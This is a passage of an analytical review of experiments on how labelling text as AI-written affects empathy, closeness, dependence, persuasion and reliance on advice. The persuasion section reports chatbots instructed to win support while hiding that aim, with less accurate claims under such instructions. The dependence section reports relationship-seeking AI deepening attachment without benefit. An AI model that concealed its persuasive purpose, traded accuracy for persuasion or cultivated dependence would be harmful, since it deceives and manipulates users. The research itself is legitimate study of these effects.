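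This does not contradict the lower empathy ratings that Rubin and colleagues found. In a pilot survey, 199 people rated the capacity for empathy they expected from humans at an average of 6.41 on a seven-point scale, and from AI at 2.69. An AI's reply can easily exceed that low expectation and still seem less empathic than the same reply from a person. The effectiveness questions were about whether people could "really count on" this form of support after future bad encounters. A chatbot is always available, so it could score well on that even if it had comforted them no more than a human would.

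All these outcomes are self-reports taken minutes after a brief exchange. They don't show whether the label affects how someone feels the next day, or how close people grow to a partner over a longer conversation.

### Will familiarity shrink the penalty?

Yin reports in *AI vs. Human Empathy* that people who already feel positively about AI show a smaller penalty. Using chatbots might therefore reduce the penalty if it makes people like AI more. But people who like AI may differ in other ways that explain the result, and liking AI is not the same as being used to it.

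Comparing studies over time gives little sign of a decline so far. Zhao's estimate from late 2025 was no smaller than the original. But Zhao's participants had a median age of 46.5, while the original ones averaged 28.4, so the comparison could have missed a decline among people of the same age. A better test would assign some people to use a chatbot for several weeks and then show everyone identical replies under both labels.

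Familiarity could also remove an advantage of AI support. Raveendhran and Foulk note that if such support impresses people partly because they expect so little, the effect may fade as expectations rise.

The gap could also close because human messages lose value. Perry warns in the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that messages may stop seeming sincere once people assume they are all AI-generated. The label experiments would then show a smaller penalty for AI, even though AI messages comforted people no more than before.

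## Does knowing it is an AI prevent closeness and dependence?

A reply can comfort someone who feels no bond with its author. Closeness usually takes a longer exchange in which both sides talk about themselves. *Dependence*, meaning a felt need to keep using a chatbot or continued use after it stops helping, takes longer still. The experiments that vary whether the partner is labeled a human or an AI measure closeness after conversations of up to half an hour. The trials that measure dependence last for weeks, but everyone in them knows that the partner is an AI.

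### Fast friends with a supposed AI

Psychologists use the *Fast Friends Procedure* to make strangers feel close quickly. Two people take turns answering the same questions, which become increasingly personal. Kleinert and colleagues ran a written version with 492 students at German universities. Participants swapped names, ages, places of residence and fields of study with a supposed partner. They then answered either eight small-talk questions or eight "deep-talk" questions on topics such as their most treasured memory or what they value most in a friendship. After each answer, they read their partner's answer, which either a person or the language model PaLM 2 had written in advance.

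Participants reported how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which stood for themselves and their partner. The circles overlapped more in each successive picture. Participants did this after the introductions and again at the end.

All 322 participants in the first study thought their partner was human. The second study covered only deep talk and compared 164 participants from the first study with 170 others who had learned beforehand that their partner was an AI.

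The AI label reduced closeness but did not prevent it. Closeness rose by 1.03 points on average under the AI label (95 percent interval 0.83 to 1.22) and by 1.21 points under the human label. People with a supposed AI partner ended up less close, at 3.72 against 4.17 for those with a supposed human partner. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.028) and amounts to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

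The "AI" in this experiment was unusual because it claimed to be a 25-year-old student and described its treasured memories. Anyone who believed the label had to conclude that it had invented them. A chatbot that speaks as itself might do better or worse, and Kleinert and colleagues accept that the invented characters may limit how far their results apply to ordinary chatbots.

### Working through the two-by-two

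Kleinert and colleagues report separate closeness averages for human-written and AI-written replies under the human label, but only a combined average of 3.72 under the AI label. Across both labels, closeness averaged 3.77 with human-written replies and 4.11 with AI-written ones. Given the averages under the human label and groups of roughly equal size, the averages under the AI label must be about 3.69 for human-written replies and 3.75 for AI-written ones. These two figures are calculated from the published averages, not from the raw data, which the team has made public.

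| | Human label | AI label (derived) | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written replies | 3.85 | about 3.69 | −0.16 |
| AI-written replies | 4.48 | about 3.75 | −0.73 |
| Content effect | +0.63 | +0.06 | Interaction: −0.57 |

The AI's replies seem to create more closeness than human ones when labelled as human. This advantage may disappear when the replies are labelled as AI, or it may be much the same under both labels. The paper's title draws the first conclusion, ending with the words "but only when labelled as human", but the test of the interaction was not significant (p = 0.155). With a standard deviation of about 1.84 and 334 participants, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.40, which gives a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 0.2.

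The AI-labeled groups are also too small to show on their own whether the AI label cancels the benefit of the AI's wording. The estimated content effect in those groups is 0.06, with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the AI's replies could have had nearly the same advantage there as under the human label. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that the AI label lowers closeness on average, but much weaker evidence that it cancels the benefit of the wording.

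### How much of the gap was there from the start?

Under the human label, closeness in the deep-talk groups rose by an average of 1.33 points with AI-written replies and 1.07 with human-written ones. Subtracting these rises from the final scores gives starting scores of about 3.15 and 2.78. The groups had not yet read anything different, because everyone's introductions came from the same AI-generated characters, so the 0.37-point gap in starting scores must be due to chance. That gap makes up more than half of the AI's final advantage of 0.63 points.

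The remaining 0.26 points are not statistically significant (interval about −0.1 to 0.6). Properly adjusting for the starting scores would probably put the AI's advantage between 0.26 and 0.63 points.

The same problem affects the comparison with small talk. In small talk, the human-written replies scored higher (4.33 against 3.82), though not significantly. The reversal between small talk and deep talk was significant (p = 0.005), and Kleinert and colleagues made it their main finding about AI-written replies. But about two thirds of the reversal was already present after the introductions.

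Kleinert and colleagues planned in advance to analyze only the final scores. They argue that subtracting the starting scores would remove part of what they wanted to study, because people's attitudes to AI already affect their first rating. This is a good argument when measuring the effect of the label, which participants saw before they rated anything. It does not apply to the effect of who wrote the deep-talk replies, because participants had not read those when they gave their first rating.

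Participants whose partner was labelled human started with a closeness score of about 2.96, and those whose partner was labelled an AI started at about 2.69. So 0.27 of the final 0.45-point gap existed before the first deep question. Closeness then grew by 0.18 points less under the AI label, but the interval for that difference runs from about −0.1 to 0.45, which includes zero.

The label may therefore mainly make people feel less close to their partner at the start. If so, the gap would stay about the same size over time, and someone who kept talking to an AI could still become very close to it. If the label also slows the growth of closeness, the gap would widen with every conversation. Fifteen minutes of conversation is too short to show which is true.

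### Why the replies and the label might matter

Kleinert and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage in deep talk to its openness, which they measured with software that counts words about oneself, emotions and social life. The AI-written replies scored 38.0 and the human-written ones 32.3, and participants felt somewhat closer to partners who scored higher (a correlation of 0.24).

This explanation rests on twelve partners, six of them invented students who all came from one prompt. The human writers also had a reason to hold back, for example about painful memories, because they answered in a laboratory alongside nine other people of the same gender and knew that one of them would read the answers afterwards. The AI-written answers were not subject to this pressure. Humans who expected to stay anonymous might have written more openly and closed the gap.

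Deep talk also did not produce more closeness than small talk, although pairs who go through the Fast Friends questions usually end up closer than pairs who chat about trivial things. This may be because the replies were written in advance and could not be adapted to what participants said.

The proposed explanation for the label effect is motivation. People wrote shorter answers to a supposed AI, and those who wrote more felt closer. But the difference in length was only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the correlation between length and closeness was 0.26. Even if writing more makes people feel closer, the shorter answers would account for only about a quarter of the label effect. The share of words that revealed something personal was almost identical under both labels.

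### Two more experiments on the label

Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2025), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with ChatGPT*, told Germans and Canadians that the study was testing a matchmaking algorithm. Participants answered ten questions similar to those in the Fast Friends procedure, then read the answers of their "perfect match", who was described as either a human or an AI. ChatGPT had written all of the match's answers. Among the 307 people in the analysis, the label had no significant effect on closeness or on interest in love, friendship or sex with the match. Szczuka and colleagues conclude that the quality of the text matters more than its supposed author.

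Average closeness was nevertheless higher under the human label (4.11) than under the AI label (3.85) on a seven-picture version of the circle scale, as in Freiburg. The difference is 0.16 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.06 to 0.39, which includes the Freiburg result.

The reported test found almost no difference because it adjusted for how much people liked the answers. Participants gave that rating after seeing the label, and the AI label lowered it from 5.39 to 5.09. Each extra point of liking went with about one extra point of closeness, so the adjustment removed roughly 0.30 points from a gap of 0.26. If the label makes people like the answers less and therefore feel less close, the adjustment removes the effect the experiment was meant to find.

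Szczuka and colleagues also excluded 192 of their 543 recruits for misidentifying what they had been matched with. The final analysis covered 136 people under the human label and 171 under the AI label. Excluding people who disbelieved the human label may have exaggerated closeness in that group. The study is therefore weak evidence either way on whether the label has an effect.

In a third experiment, *Human or Not?* (Huang-Isherwood, Cho and colleagues, 2025), 126 people chatted live for 30 minutes with trained members of the research team, about either politics or casual topics. Participants who thought their partner was human reported a more positive relationship than those who thought they were chatting with a bot.

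This is the longest of the three conversations and the only one in which the partner could respond to what people wrote, so the result includes any effect the label had on the conversation itself. With 126 people, the observed difference between labels has to be at least about 0.35 standard deviations to reach significance. If the true effect is closer to the quarter of a standard deviation found in Freiburg, any significant result from a study this size would overestimate it.

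### Getting the partner one did not want

The same label can attract one person and put off another. In the five-minute conversations that Shi and colleagues arranged, some people got the kind of partner they had wanted and others did not. The researchers always told people truthfully whether they were talking to an AI or a human stranger, so comparing the two kinds of partner can't separate the effect of the belief from the effect of the words. The AI wrote about 57 words per message, and the human listeners wrote about 15.

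People who had wanted an AI were much more satisfied with the AI than with a human, by 1.22 points on a seven-point scale. They also found it more empathic and enjoyed the conversation more. People who had wanted a human were 0.52 points more satisfied with the AI, but did not rate it significantly higher on empathy, enjoyment or their wish to continue. A test by Shi and colleagues confirmed that the AI's advantage differed between the two groups. Their title says that AI support is better "only when chosen", which is nearly right, although people who had wanted a human were still more satisfied with the AI.

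An automated rater scored the AI's messages as equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted to talk to an AI. So people's expectations of an AI may have affected how they experienced similar messages. But researchers can't assign preferences at random, and people who want to talk to an AI may differ from others in many other ways.

Even people who had wanted to talk to a human were more likely to choose an AI next time if they had talked to an AI. Knowing it was an AI did not prevent this change in preference. The preference is still far from dependence, because people chose only between an AI and a human stranger, and they did so minutes after the chat.

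The team's 28-day trial comes closer, since its question about discussing personal issues did not limit the human option to strangers. Participants could also choose both an AI and a human, so they could come to like an AI more without giving up the human option. The share who would choose a human still fell from 82.6 to 72.3 percent among people assigned to personal conversations with ChatGPT, but barely changed among those assigned to impersonal topics (83.1 to 81.6 percent). Both groups used the same chatbot every day and knew it was an AI, so the shift seems to depend on what they talked about.

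The way the AI responded may have contributed. People were more likely to choose an AI afterwards if ChatGPT had validated their feelings more often. However, people who bring more problems to a chatbot also receive more validation, so this correlation could reflect what they already wanted from it.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang and colleagues, reports other results from the same trial, which collected more than 300,000 messages. The trial's outcomes included emotional dependence and *problematic use*, a scale on which higher scores mean more harmful engagement. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), both depended on whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot and on the type of conversation. People who trusted the chatbot more or felt more drawn to it at the start became more dependent.

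The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare kinds of use but cannot show how a month of use affects dependence overall. The analysis also covers only the 981 people, of the 2,539 who enrolled, who kept up their daily conversations and surveys. People who disliked the chatbot, or who felt it was becoming bad for them, may have dropped out.

### A month with an AI that seeks a relationship

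Short experiments show that an AI's manner affects closeness even when people know it is an AI. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), people felt closer to an AI that was warmer or more competent. Going from the least to the most warmth increased closeness nearly twice as much as going from the least to the most competence.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether such effects last. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team altered the model with a *steering vector*, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Here the trait was seeking a relationship, for example by showing emotion, joking, claiming personal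 experiences and gradually revealing more about itself. Each participant got one of five versions, from very cold to very warm.

This design measures how content affects people who all know they are talking to an AI. On 100-point scales, participants given the relationship-seeking versions were 6.0 points sadder when conversations ended, felt 10.3 points better understood, and were 5.8 points more interested in having an AI companion in future. The effects peaked at a moderate level of relationship-seeking, and the warmest version put people off. The team estimated that typical models released in 2025 were already a little over halfway from the unaltered model to that peak.

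Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking a conversation from wanting more of it. In the first session, people found the warm, relationship-seeking versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, this lead had shrunk to 4 points, partly because the warm versions became less appealing and partly because people got used to the cold ones. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations increased, and did so faster with the warm versions. Researchers associate this pattern of wanting more of something while enjoying it less with addiction.

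The evidence that this happened to individuals is less clear. Kirk and colleagues classified 23 percent of participants as liking the AI less while wanting it more, but random variation in ratings would produce that pattern in some people, so the figure alone is weak evidence. Comparing the versions is more useful. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern, though the statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test). Sadness also rose mostly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose daily access, and it rose with the cold versions too.

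As a behavioral measure, the team let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high as those of a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, which suggests that ordinary politeness may not be the whole explanation. The warm versions taken together did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

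A month of warm conversation brought no measurable benefit to mental health or social life. The difference in emotional health between the warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05, which rules out all but a tiny effect. People who discussed emotional topics ended up slightly worse off (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. The trial found no general harm from the warm AI, but it did find that people can become more attached to an AI without being better off for it.

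The trial also cannot show how much attachment the AI label prevented. Participants might have become far more attached if they had thought a person was writing to them every weekday. To find out, researchers would have to deceive people for a month about a growing relationship, which would be much harder to justify than deceiving them for fifteen minutes.

### What one session cannot show

People's willingness to use an AI again, measured right after one conversation, may not last a month. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes experiments in which people chatted with a program for eight minutes and were more willing to use it again if it validated their feelings. But in Kirk and colleagues' separate single-session study of 1,506 people, one conversation with a relationship-seeking AI had no detectable effect on interest in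 AI companionship a month later.

A single session can also exaggerate an AI's appeal, as the warm versions' shrinking lead shows. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences people express in single interactions. Such training would favor a warm manner whose appeal partly wears off, and developers would not see the attachment that develops later.

Some of the difference between human and AI partners may appear only over time, as human partners disappoint people. Experiments with prewritten answers can miss this because the human partner has no chance to stop replying. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026) followed people who had either a human or an openly artificial exercise partner. Participants described the AI as steady and friendly but limited in depth. Responsive human partners gave a stronger feeling that someone was there, but some participants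 felt rejected when their partner lost interest.

People who choose an AI companion and keep using it can become very attached to it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which users of Replika, a companion app, felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below all their human relationships. Both groups presumably knew they were using an AI, so this knowledge cannot explain the difference. The apps have different purposes, but they also attract different people, and those who feel no bond with a companion app are likely to stop using it.

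Effects on a person's other relationships may take even longer to appear. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with the AI predicted lower well-being, which the researchers link to less contact with other people. The direction of cause is uncertain, because people may turn to a companion when they are already losing touch with friends. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 63 percent who did not return, but the adjustment depends on assumptions about why they left. Experiments on this question are beginning to appear, including *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title gives its main result.

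Longer studies also need a good measure of dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) compared existing questionnaires with young adults' own judgements of whether they depended on AI, and found that the two did not fully agree, particularly when the questionnaires relied on time spent. Someone may use a chatbot all day at work without feeling dependent on it, or talk to one for only ten minutes every night and feel unable to stop.

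Finally, what people believe about a partner labelled as an AI may change over time. Participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues knew throughout that they were talking to an AI. At the end of the four weeks, they still saw it as more of a tool than a friend, but those with a relationship-seeking version had moved 14 points towards "friend". They were also 5 points more inclined to believe that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, a shift that did not appear after a single conversation.

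## Does knowing it is an AI make it less persuasive?

Experimenters usually measure persuasion by asking people how strongly they support a policy or believe a claim, presenting an argument, and asking again. Most experiments that vary whether the argument is labeled as coming from an AI have found that the label makes little or no difference to how much people change their answers, but one on COVID-19 conspiracy theories found a large difference.

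### One message, three labels

The simplest test is *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o under an AI label, a human label or no label. The researchers chose four policies that were not widely debated, such as importing prescription drugs, so that participants would be open to persuasion. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

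Gallegos and colleagues found that support rose 1.04 points less under the AI label than under the human label, with a 95 percent interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference is significant. A modest penalty is still possible, because at the low end of the first interval the AI label would remove three tenths of the message's effect.

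Disbelief in the labels cannot have hidden much of the effect of belief. Of the participants given the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it, and 89.3 percent of those given the human label believed that one. The labels therefore shifted belief by at least about 84 percentage points. Dividing the 1.04-point difference by that shift gives an estimated effect of belief of at most about 1.2 points.

The researchers had also planned an analysis without the participants who disbelieved their label. Excluding them raised the difference to 1.82 points (−3.74 to 0.10, p = 0.063), more than the correction for disbelief can explain. This analysis dropped 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group. If the people who doubted that a human had written the message were also less impressed by it, dropping them would have made the human label look more effective. The borderline result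 is therefore weaker evidence of a label effect than its p-value suggests.

Older participants moved 3.13 points less under the AI label than under the human label (−5.80 to −0.46, p = 0.044 after a correction for multiple tests). This is plausible if older people are less used to AI, but the researchers examined five characteristics and only age had a significant effect, so the result needs a replication designed to test it.

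The AI label may also have made the AI seem more credible than a plain "AI-generated" label would, because it called the model an expert trained in US policy. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and Gallegos and colleagues expect that a label could matter more for personal or emotional appeals.

### Arguing with a supposed human

In a conversation, people can object, and their willingness to concede may depend on whether they think they are talking to a person or an AI. Some may find it easier to back down when talking to an AI because no one will think less of them, while others may resent being corrected by one.

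Two experiments had a language model argue against participants' beliefs and varied whether it was labelled as an AI. Boissin and colleagues found no significant effect of the label or of a more human-like writing style. Confidence fell by about 10 points among people who defended a conspiracy theory and 5 points among those who defended another belief that experts reject. Ballot and colleagues predicted that the AI label would make the model more persuasive, but it made the model less persuasive. Confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by 12.9 points under the human label and 7.1 under the AI label, a difference of 5.9 points (2.6 to 9.2).

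| | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs discussed | Conspiracy theories of any kind, or other beliefs experts reject | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
| Human label | "Expert" | Communication student, journalist or social worker in training |
| Conversation | Two rounds with GPT-4o | Three rounds with Claude Sonnet 4 |
| People compared | 955 | 367 |
| People who doubted the human label | Kept in the main analysis | 87 removed |
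| Label effect | None detected | 5.9 points in favor of the human label |

The topic is one possible explanation. Ballot and colleagues argue that people care more about where an argument comes from when it concerns their own health. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, whereas someone defending a theory about the Kennedy assassination has less at stake. They also suggest that people had become more wary of AI by the time of their study. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Testing the first would require randomly assigning people to discuss either a health belief or another kind of belief.

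The wording of the human label also differed, but this doesn't easily explain the results. Expertise should have made the human label more persuasive in the study by Boissin and colleagues, yet the labels that did better than the AI were those describing students, journalists and trainee social workers. People who distrust official accounts may also distrust experts and find a student less threatening, but the three human labels in the COVID-19 study worked about equally well.

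A more serious problem is that some participants doubted the label, which could have hidden part of its effect. Among people told they were talking to an expert, 45 percent later described the partner in words that implied a human, 21 percent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues also found no difference after excluding those who suspected an AI, though such exclusions can bias the comparison.

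Ballot and colleagues removed everyone who doubted the human label, about a third of that group (87 of 269), but removed nobody from the AI-label group for a similar reason. The people who remained in the human-label group may have been more trusting in general. If the 87 had changed their minds as much as the AI-label group did, including them would lower the human-label average from 12.9 to 11.0 points and shrink the label effect from 5.9 to 4.0. If they had not changed their minds at all, the effect would be only 1.7 points, too small to distinguish from chance in this sample. Both scenarios are hypothetical, but they show how much the result depends on the excluded participants.

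The two studies may also conflict less than their titles suggest, because the larger one could have missed a modest effect. Boissin and colleagues report an interval of 2.75 to 7.48 points for the difference between conspiracy theories and other beliefs. The labels divided the sample about as evenly as belief type did, so the interval for the label effect should also extend about 2.4 points on either side of the estimate. Since the p-value for the label effect was above 0.25, the estimate must be within about 1.4 points of zero. An effect of up to about 3.8 points is therefore consistent with the data. A human label that added 3 points in both experiments would just about fit both results.

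Participants in the COVID-19 study rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, and as less of a threat to their freedom to decide. This contradicts the machine heuristic, which predicts that people will see a computer as the impartial party. Ballot and colleagues estimate that perceived neutrality accounts for most of the label effect. But they measured it after the conversation, when people who had changed their minds had a reason to call their partner neutral.

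### Telling people what the chatbot is trying to do

A notice can tell people what the chatbot has been instructed to do, as well as that it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared these two kinds of information in their British experiment in July 2026. Each participant talked to GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The chatbot's instructions were to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that aim.

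One group saw no notice, and another saw only the AI card and banner, which were modeled on the European Union's new labeling rule. The third group's card also included an *intent disclosure*, which warned that the chatbot had been "instructed to change your opinion", named the position the chatbot would defend, and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its purpose.

Support rose by 12.6 points without a notice, 13.1 with the AI notice and 6.3 with the intent disclosure. The estimated effect of the AI notice is 0.06 points, smaller than the 0.5-point gap between the first two figures, because the group without a notice supported the policies slightly more at the start and so had less room to move. The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the AI notice alone (4.4 to 9.3).

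Almost everyone in the British study knew they were talking to an AI even without a notice, and 29.5 percent of the group without one remembered seeing an AI label that had never appeared. This probably explains why the label didn't make the AI less persuasive there, but it can't explain the result for written messages. Only 31 percent of the people who read an unlabeled policy message thought an AI had written it, and the AI label raised this to about 95 percent without reducing the message's effect.

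The intent disclosure seems to have made people argue back. They were more aware that someone was trying to persuade them, looked harder for flaws and rated the conversation as more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They also judged the campaign behind the chatbot more harshly, an effect the AI notice did not have. However, the researchers asked these questions after measuring support for the policy, so the answers cannot prove that arguing back caused the drop in persuasion.

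Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded, which could explain part of the reduction. Asking again a few weeks later, in a survey with no visible connection to the experiment, would help show whether the difference in persuasion was real.

Only 79 percent of the third group later recalled the intent disclosure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore divided its effect by the share of people whose recall it changed, which gives a reduction of 8.6 points among those who remembered it. Unlike the 6.8-point estimate, this one assumes that the disclosure had no effect on anyone who later forgot it. That seems doubtful, because a warning can make people skeptical during a conversation even if they can't recall it afterwards.

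Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) found in *Just the Facts* that a simpler warning had much less effect. Confidence in a conspiracy theory fell by 10.9 points after an ordinary conversation with an AI, and by 9.1 points when the researchers had told people that the AI would try to change their minds. After adjusting for initial belief, they estimated that the warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points, with a range from a 6.1-point reduction to a 2.5-point increase. Only 132 people received the warning, so the experiment could reliably detect its effect only if it cut persuasion by more than half.

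The results therefore don't clearly conflict, but there are good reasons why the British disclosure might have worked better. It revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its purpose, which could make people suspicious. Participants also knew that the conversation was campaign outreach. In the conspiracy experiment, the AI argued against a belief that people had just described, so its aim was probably obvious without a warning. An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly including or omitting the instruction to conceal.

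People also react to information about a chatbot's slant. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that chatbots are less persuasive when people perceive them as politically biased. The stronger of its two treatments lowered ratings of how persuasive the chatbot was by 0.31 standard deviations, and general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10.

Less persuasion is not always better for the person being persuaded. The British experiment did not test whether the intent disclosure made people reject false claims more often than true ones. If the disclosure made them equally skeptical of both, it would protect them from a dishonest campaign but would also make a health service's accurate advice less effective.

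### Why can credibility fall while attitudes still move?

Studies that ask readers to rate news find a more consistent penalty for AI labels. A meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park combined 41 results from 31 studies and found that people rated both the article and its source as slightly less credible when the label named an AI instead of a human. Wang and Huang's earlier *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* found a small loss of credibility across 30 experiments, but no overall effect on how people evaluated the news itself.

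Kim and colleagues also found a larger penalty from the AI label when a human had written the article. Experiments that put an AI label on a journalist's work may therefore overestimate the penalty for truthfully labeling an AI-written article.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that an AI label can lower readers' ratings of a text while barely changing their attitudes to the issue. A representative sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. Half saw a line at the end stating that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's rated accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in the policy, but support for the policy barely changed (−0.02 points, p = 0.616).

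Wang and colleagues suggest that support for a policy rests on lasting political values, which one label is unlikely to shift. This is plausible for basic income, but Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which people had weak opinions and still found no significant label effect. The British study also measured support only once, after everyone had read an article. It therefore doesn't show that the article persuaded anyone, and if it didn't, there was no persuasive effect for the label to reduce.

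A simpler explanation is that a small loss of credibility produces an even smaller loss of persuasion. Suppose a message moves people in proportion to how accurate they think it is. Without a label, they rate its accuracy at 60 out of 100 and it moves them 10 points. If the AI label lowers the rating to 56, about the drop that Wang and colleagues found, the message would still move them 9.3 points. Gallegos and colleagues needed 1,500 people to have a good chance of detecting a 3-point difference between labels. Detecting a 0.7-point difference would take about 30,000.

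In practice, even that may overstate the loss, because people can doubt a source and still accept its argument. Someone who thinks ChatGPT often makes mistakes may read its claim that a drug costs three times as much in the United States as in Canada, find this plausible, and change their mind about importing the drug. The reader's view of the author matters less once the argument gives reasons that seem good on their own.

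Costello and colleagues tested how much those reasons matter by changing what the AI said. When they instructed it to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the ordinary conversation. Roughly halving the length of the AI's replies did not detectably weaken the effect. In a second study, a single tailored message had an estimated 79 percent of the effect of a whole conversation.

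They also pooled three experiments with 2,594 people to see whether trust in AI mattered. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with 2.1 points more persuasion, but people whose trust was one standard deviation below average still moved 10.7 points more than a comparison group who discussed something else. Trust was not randomly assigned, so people who trust AI may differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that credibility helps somewhat and isn't essential.

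Readers who judge an argument by how convincing its facts look, and not by who supplied them, have little protection when those facts are wrong. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr took their chatbot's instructions from an earlier study in which 62 percent of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to persuade with information, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

An AI label should reduce persuasion more when the content is itself the evidence. A sound argument about drug prices remains sound whoever wrote it, but a photograph of a flooded street supports the claim that the street flooded only if someone actually took it there, so an AI label gives people a good reason to discount it. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

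### Are AI-written arguments more persuasive than human ones?

This question is about content, so the label effects above cannot answer it. An AI's arguments could be much better than a human's, or worse, and in either case an AI label might not make them less persuasive.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, language models were 0.02 standard deviations more persuasive than humans, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Results differed widely between studies, which varied in topic, model and whether people read one message or held a conversation.

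The estimate may also mix label effects with content effects, because the inclusion criteria did not require both sides of a comparison to carry the same label. Almost half the participants came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, the study that compared chatbots with a human video. However, the evidence on written arguments suggests that the label contributes little.

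Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain why results differed between studies. After accounting for the topic and the language model used, they found that models did better in conversations than in single messages. But they fitted a statistical model with five predictors to only 12 results, and they warn that it may be fitting noise. Their search ended in May 2025, and the newest language model it covered was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their average also includes GPT-3, so it is a poor guide to how today's models compare with human persuaders.

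A larger and older body of research found a similar average effect. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarizes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and human communicators did not differ in their influence on attitudes or behavior. The AI communicators were less effective at changing what people said they intended to do, so an experiment that measured only intentions would have found a human advantage that did not appear in behavior.

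## Do people rely more on advice they think comes from an AI?

Advice on whether a bone is broken or what a repair will cost can turn out to be right or wrong. Advice experiments can therefore measure whether people were right to change their minds, as well as how far they changed them, which is what persuasion experiments mostly measure.

### Trust, reliance and the weight of advice

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. In an advice experiment, *stated trust* is how reliable people say an adviser is when asked, and *reliance* is how much the advice changes their decision. Relying on wrong advice is overreliance.

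People can trust an adviser more without relying on it more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found language models more rational, trustworthy and convincing than human advisers. But their decisions about donating money to charity did not differ by whether they had talked to a model, a human or nobody. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times, though it may have advised people less firmly in conversation.

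For numerical estimates, the usual measure of reliance is the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a repair will cost $400, an adviser says $600, and the homeowner settles on $450. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) / (600 − 400) = 0.25, meaning the homeowner moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. The measure is undefined if the advice equals the first estimate, and it becomes erratic when the two are close. If the adviser had said $410 and the homeowner had then settled on $430, the weight would be 3.

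For a choice between two answers, researchers instead count how often people follow the advice.

### Why some of the advice has to be wrong

A weight of 0.25 on the advice is too low if the repair actually costs $600 and too high if it costs $400. An experiment can therefore detect overreliance only if it includes wrong advice as well as changing the label.

The invented figures below show how often people follow advice on yes-or-no questions when half of the advice is right. The row for advice labeled as human is the baseline, and the other rows show four possible effects of labeling the advice as AI.

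| | Follow right advice | Follow wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| AI label: more reliance on all advice | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| AI label: better judgment | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| AI label: less reliance on all advice | 60% | 20% | 70% |
| AI label: crossover | 60% | 40% | 60% |

A study that used only right advice would show the same 10-point rise in reliance in the second and third rows, although people make better decisions in only one of them. In the last row, people follow less of the right advice and more of the wrong advice, but such a study would show only the drop, which would look the same as a general loss of trust.

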